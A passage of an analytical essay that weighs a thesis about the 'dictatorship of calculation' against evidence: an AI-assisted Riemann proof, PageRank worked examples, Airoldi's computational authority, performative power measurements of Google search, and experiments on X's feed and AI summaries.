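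Turing's theorem did not rule this out. It shows that no algorithm can decide every mathematical statement, but Alpöge and Claude needed to prove only one. In principle, a program could check all possible texts in order of length and stop at the first valid proof of the hypothesis. This would work, but it would take far too long to be practical. The difficulty was finding a proof quickly, and no known theorem shows that only humans can do that.

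The result is weaker evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's general thesis, because Alpöge guided much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams also says such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Smith could accept that and call the proof a triumph of narrow AI, but the defence would be awkward because "narrow" would then include some of the most admired work humans have done.

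Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI in science, points out that the checks on the proof establish the result without explaining it. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres cites a prediction by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes that, if the code passed, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. Mathematicians have traditionally relied on experts to read and judge an argument, so accepting a proof this way shifts trust from judgement to calculation. They have unusually good reasons to do so, because the hypothesis has an exact statement and the checkers work independently of one another. A judge who follows a program's forecast has neither advantage, because no formal statement defines a just verdict.

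### "Just an algorithm"

Smith plays down fears about AI programs by pointing out that they are algorithms. The mathematical physicist Pierluigi Contucci objects to this kind of dismissal in *Algoritmo a chi?* ("Who are you calling an algorithm?"), published in December 2026. He argues that calling a large language model "just an algorithm" is like calling a heat engine just a set of levers. The engine does contain rods and gears, but mechanics has no quantity for heat, and physicists needed thermodynamics to determine in which direction a transformation can go and how far.

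Contucci compares a chatbot with the sum 2/3 + 1/5 = 13/15. The sum takes three multiplications and one addition, while a chatbot may perform 10¹⁴ operations to answer a short question. He doesn't think the number of operations is decisive, since a sum of fractions with enormous numerators and denominators could take just as many. That sum would still use the rule children learn at primary school, which anyone could follow, but the steps inside a language model don't provide that kind of understanding.

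Under the definition used here, a language model is still an algorithm, and the halting theorem applies to it as it does to long division. The label explains little because it covers both. Contucci's analogy depends partly on a theory that is still a research programme, the "thermodynamics of learning" he hopes will describe when these machines succeed or fail and how efficiently. The analogy does weaken another of Smith's claims, that it is absurd to think of explaining how an algorithm with billions of parameters gets from input to output. Engineers can calculate the most work a heat engine could do without tracing every molecule in it.

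Contucci's point is also a problem for a thesis about calculation in general. If calling a language model an algorithm reveals little about what it can do, calling a credit score, a tax table or a chatbot a calculation may reveal just as little about why people obey it, and the reasons could be different in each case.

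## Evidence from society: automated decisions and predictions

We do not know what the 2018 book says about automated decisions, prediction, the economy or habits of thought, which examples it uses, whether it offers data or only argument, or whether it proposes a remedy. Zellini's theory of number is little help in assessing the social thesis because, as Barany remarks at the start of his review, the figures in a bank account matter to their owner in the same way whether or not numbers are "really real". The thesis needs evidence about people, and the researchers who have gathered such evidence do not write about Zellini.

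### How a score gains authority

PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, shows how a calculation can come to direct people. Nothing indicates that Zellini uses this example, although the mathematics is close to that of his 2013 book on matrices and fast algorithms. *Fidarsi degli algoritmi?* (2020) ("Trusting algorithms?") presents the ranking problem with dots for pages and arrows for links. Each page needs a score that reflects its importance, and links from more important pages should count for more. Each page therefore divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and its own score is the sum of the shares it receives.

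Suppose that page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. If *a*, *b* and *c* are their scores, then

*a* = *c*, *b* = *a*/2, *c* = *a*/2 + *b*.

With a total of 1, the only solution is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. For billions of pages it is easier to start from equal scores and apply the rule again and again:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
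| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 8 | 0.396 | 0.208 | 0.396 |

Every four rounds cut the errors to a quarter of their size. The answer is the set of values that the rule leaves unchanged, as with the averaging rule for the square root of 2.

So far the scores only describe links that people made for their own reasons. They gain authority when people use them to decide what to read. A and C are tied, but a list of results has to put one of them first. Suppose A comes first, and B's author, who wants another source on the subject, links to the first result. The scores become 4/9 for A, 2/9 for B and 3/9 for C, so A now leads. The arbitrary order of two tied pages has changed both the links and the scores calculated from them. B's author acted freely, but the new link reflects the ranking instead of the author's own judgement of the pages,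 which such a link would once have recorded.

### Two senses of power

In *Computational Authority in Platform Society* (2023), the sociologist Massimo Airoldi applies to algorithms an old distinction between "power to", the capacity to act and bring about results, and "power over", the domination of other people. A ranking algorithm has "power to", as an engine does, but a dictatorship requires "power over".

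Whether calculation itself can have power over people depends on the definition of power. Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. Calculation has no will, so on Weber's definition it has no power. But the political theorist Pamela Pansardi, whom Airoldi quotes in *Teorie e dimensioni del potere algoritmico, tra agency e dominio* (2024), points out that theorists have also attributed power over people to institutions and the structure of society. Neither has a will in the ordinary sense. Zellini's title makes literal sense only if a method of deciding can hold power in this way.

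Airoldi distinguishes several forms of power over people. One is opaque coercion, as when a bank's system denies someone a loan, whatever that person thinks of the system. Another is computational authority, which people grant to a machine because they believe in it, as when a surgeon knowingly follows a program's suggestion. Airoldi traces that belief to calculation's reputation for being objective and infallible. He also thinks the belief is fragile, because people who see a system make silly or offensive mistakes may stop trusting it.

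The thesis reconstructed from Zellini's title and other works is about computational authority, since it depends on people accepting algorithms. The word "dictatorship" fits coercion better. The difference affects which remedies would work, because the surgeon can end the program's authority by ignoring it, but the loan applicant gains nothing by no longer trusting credit scores. Authority and coercion can also combine, since the applicant may be rejected because a bank manager believes the score.

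Airoldi's survey includes a case about habits of thought. Lucas Introna, a scholar of technology and organisations, studied Turnitin, software that checks academic writing for plagiarism. He argued that students and academics gradually adopt its standard as their own and begin to police the originality of their own writing. This is an interpretation, and it doesn't show how many students changed how they write or whether teachers' warnings would have had the same effect.

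The sociologist Ori Schwarz, another of Airoldi's sources, argues that the rules behind machine learning are secret and unintelligible and, paradoxically, not calculable for the people who live under them. This complicates the ideal of "calculable" law that Giabardo criticises, because a court that relied on such a system might be less predictable even though it used more calculation.

### Measuring a platform's power

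Airoldi cites an estimate that recommendations generate about 80% of the hours people stream on Netflix. This figure doesn't measure how much recommendations change what people watch, because many viewers might have found the same films without them. To measure an algorithm's power, a researcher has to know what people would have done under a different one.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, built a definition on that comparison. A prediction is "performative" if it changes what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), uses traffic as an example: drivers who see a forecast choose their routes accordingly, so a company that changes its forecasts can change the traffic. Performative power is the most that a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

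P = sup over *f* of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(*u*), z_f(*u*))].

Here U is the set of people using the service, and the sum runs over each person *u*. z(*u*) is what that person does now, and z_f(*u*) is what they would do if the firm made the change *f*. The distance between the two could be a number of minutes or clicks, E averages over chance, and "sup" takes the largest result among the changes open to the firm. If the most effective change made half of the users watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, P would be ten minutes, although total viewing would stay the same. P measures how much people's behaviour changes, but not whether the change is good for them.

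An outsider can rarely test every possible change, but testing any single one gives a minimum for P. To find such a minimum for search engines, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension called Powermeter, described in *An engine not a camera* (2024). Eighty-five volunteers used it between September 2023 and January 2024. At each search, it randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes, sometimes with a swap as well. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice. The researchers discarded data from each participant's first four days, when they might have been self-conscious, and kept 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

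Google's first result had a click rate of 43% in its usual place and 24% after swapping places with the second, a loss of 44% of its clicks. Swapping it with the third result lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points. Shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of cases. In those cases, a one-place demotion, advertisements and shopping boxes together reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

These numbers are relevant to the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for demoting rival price-comparison services and giving its own a prominent place. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a hypothetical rival that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those visitors arrive when it ranks first or second. They reduce the 66% loss by a fifth, because demotion from second place costs less.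 Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic. So there is good evidence for the economic part of Zellini's thesis, which has the least support in his other works, at least where one company controls how businesses reach customers.

The volunteers were people whom the researchers knew or contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a two-place demotion, which makes a large effect credible. The experiment doesn't show why people click as they do. Powermeter swapped results at random, so users were following an order that no ranking algorithm had produced. They may have trusted Google, or they may have started at the top, as they would with a printed list. Only trust would count as computational authority. Telling half of the participants about the swaps would help to separate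 the two explanations. Either way, users still exercised some judgement, because the result Google ranked first drew more clicks at the top of the page than the results that replaced it there.

### Feeds and AI summaries

A study in *Nature* comes closer to measuring convictions than data on clicks do. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave active American users of the social network X either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their political priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald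 Trump. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

The asymmetry may explain why earlier researchers, who switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms, found no political effects. The algorithm also changed which accounts people followed, and people keep following those accounts after it is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the feed changed opinions, but they detected no effect on partisanship.

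A chronological feed also follows an algorithm, one that sorts posts by time, so the experiment compared two algorithms. One shifted opinions relative to the other, which is strong evidence that the choice of algorithm matters. Because both feeds relied on calculation, the experiment provides no evidence for or against a thesis about calculation itself.

Google's AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the usual results, go further than a ranking because they offer an answer instead of a list of places to look. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that, on results pages from April 2025, users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Summaries may appear for different kinds of questions, so this comparison can't establish that they caused the difference.

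*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week randomised trial by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users, in which AI summaries substantially reduced clicks to other sites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which probably describes the same trial, reports that clicks on ordinary results fell by 38% and searches ending without a click rose by 33%, while users said they were no more satisfied. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to calculation replacing judgement, because a reader who stops at the summary no longer compares sources, although little judgement is lost on simple factual questions such as the boiling point of water.

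### Calculation or its owners

An obvious objection to Zellini's title is that firms and states hold the power, and calculation is only their instrument. In *Algoritmi di libertà* ("Algorithms of freedom", 2018), the Italian journalist Michele Mezza asks whether a power as great as digital profiling can belong only to whoever pays the most for it. He sees a conflict between users and the global companies that own the systems. According to Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that held a debate on the book, he proposes a political remedy in which cities, universities, professions and groups of consumers bargain over computing power.

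PageRank gives this objection some support. The version that Google's founders published shares out 15% of the total score equally among all pages in each round. Without this correction, a closed group of pages that link only to one another could absorb the score of the rest. In the three-page example, the correction breaks the tie and puts C ahead of A by 0.397 to 0.388. Once the 15% is set, the result follows by arithmetic, but people chose that figure, and a user who sees C at the top has no way of knowing that they did.

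Recent work on platforms also points to the role of their owners. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a platform steers collective action by choosing which users see one another. Showing more of the users inclined to act raises participation, and showing more of the reluctant ones lowers it. Within two limits, the platform can choose whether participation rises or falls. Real companies are well placed to learn how much they can change participation. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that they routinely run large experiments on their users and typically don't disclose them, while independent researchers have few ways to run their own.

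Zellini could reply that owners do not fully control what they own. Airoldi describes a school of sociologists who stress that machine-learning systems derive their rules from data, so developers set the goal without specifying each decision. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives an example from a large randomised experiment. A platform ran a content-moderation campaign for the public good, and its recommendation system learned from users' responses. The feed changed, and people became more engaged with the platform, even after the campaign ended. The company hadn't planned this, but platforms usually profit from engagement, so the example hardly shows calculation working against its owner's interests. Airoldi also warns that too much talk of autonomous machines makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

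A better reply starts from competition. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly can have great performative power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none, because users can leave. This seems to support the objection, since the power appears to come from the firm's market position. But performative power measures what one firm could achieve by changing its own algorithm. If two banks rely on the same credit score, neither has much power alone, because customers can go to the other, yet an applicant with a low score has no chance at either. If each bank also believes that it would lose money by abandoning the score, the score constrains the lenders as well as the borrowers. Zellini could call this a dictatorship of calculation, and no measure of a single firm's power would detect it.

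Researchers could test this reply by following a commercial bank, a cooperative and a public loan agency before and after all three adopt the same kind of scoring. If their decisions had differed in line with their aims, and they then began to refuse the same people, the method would explain something that ownership does not. If their decisions still differed as much as before, Mezza's explanation would be better.
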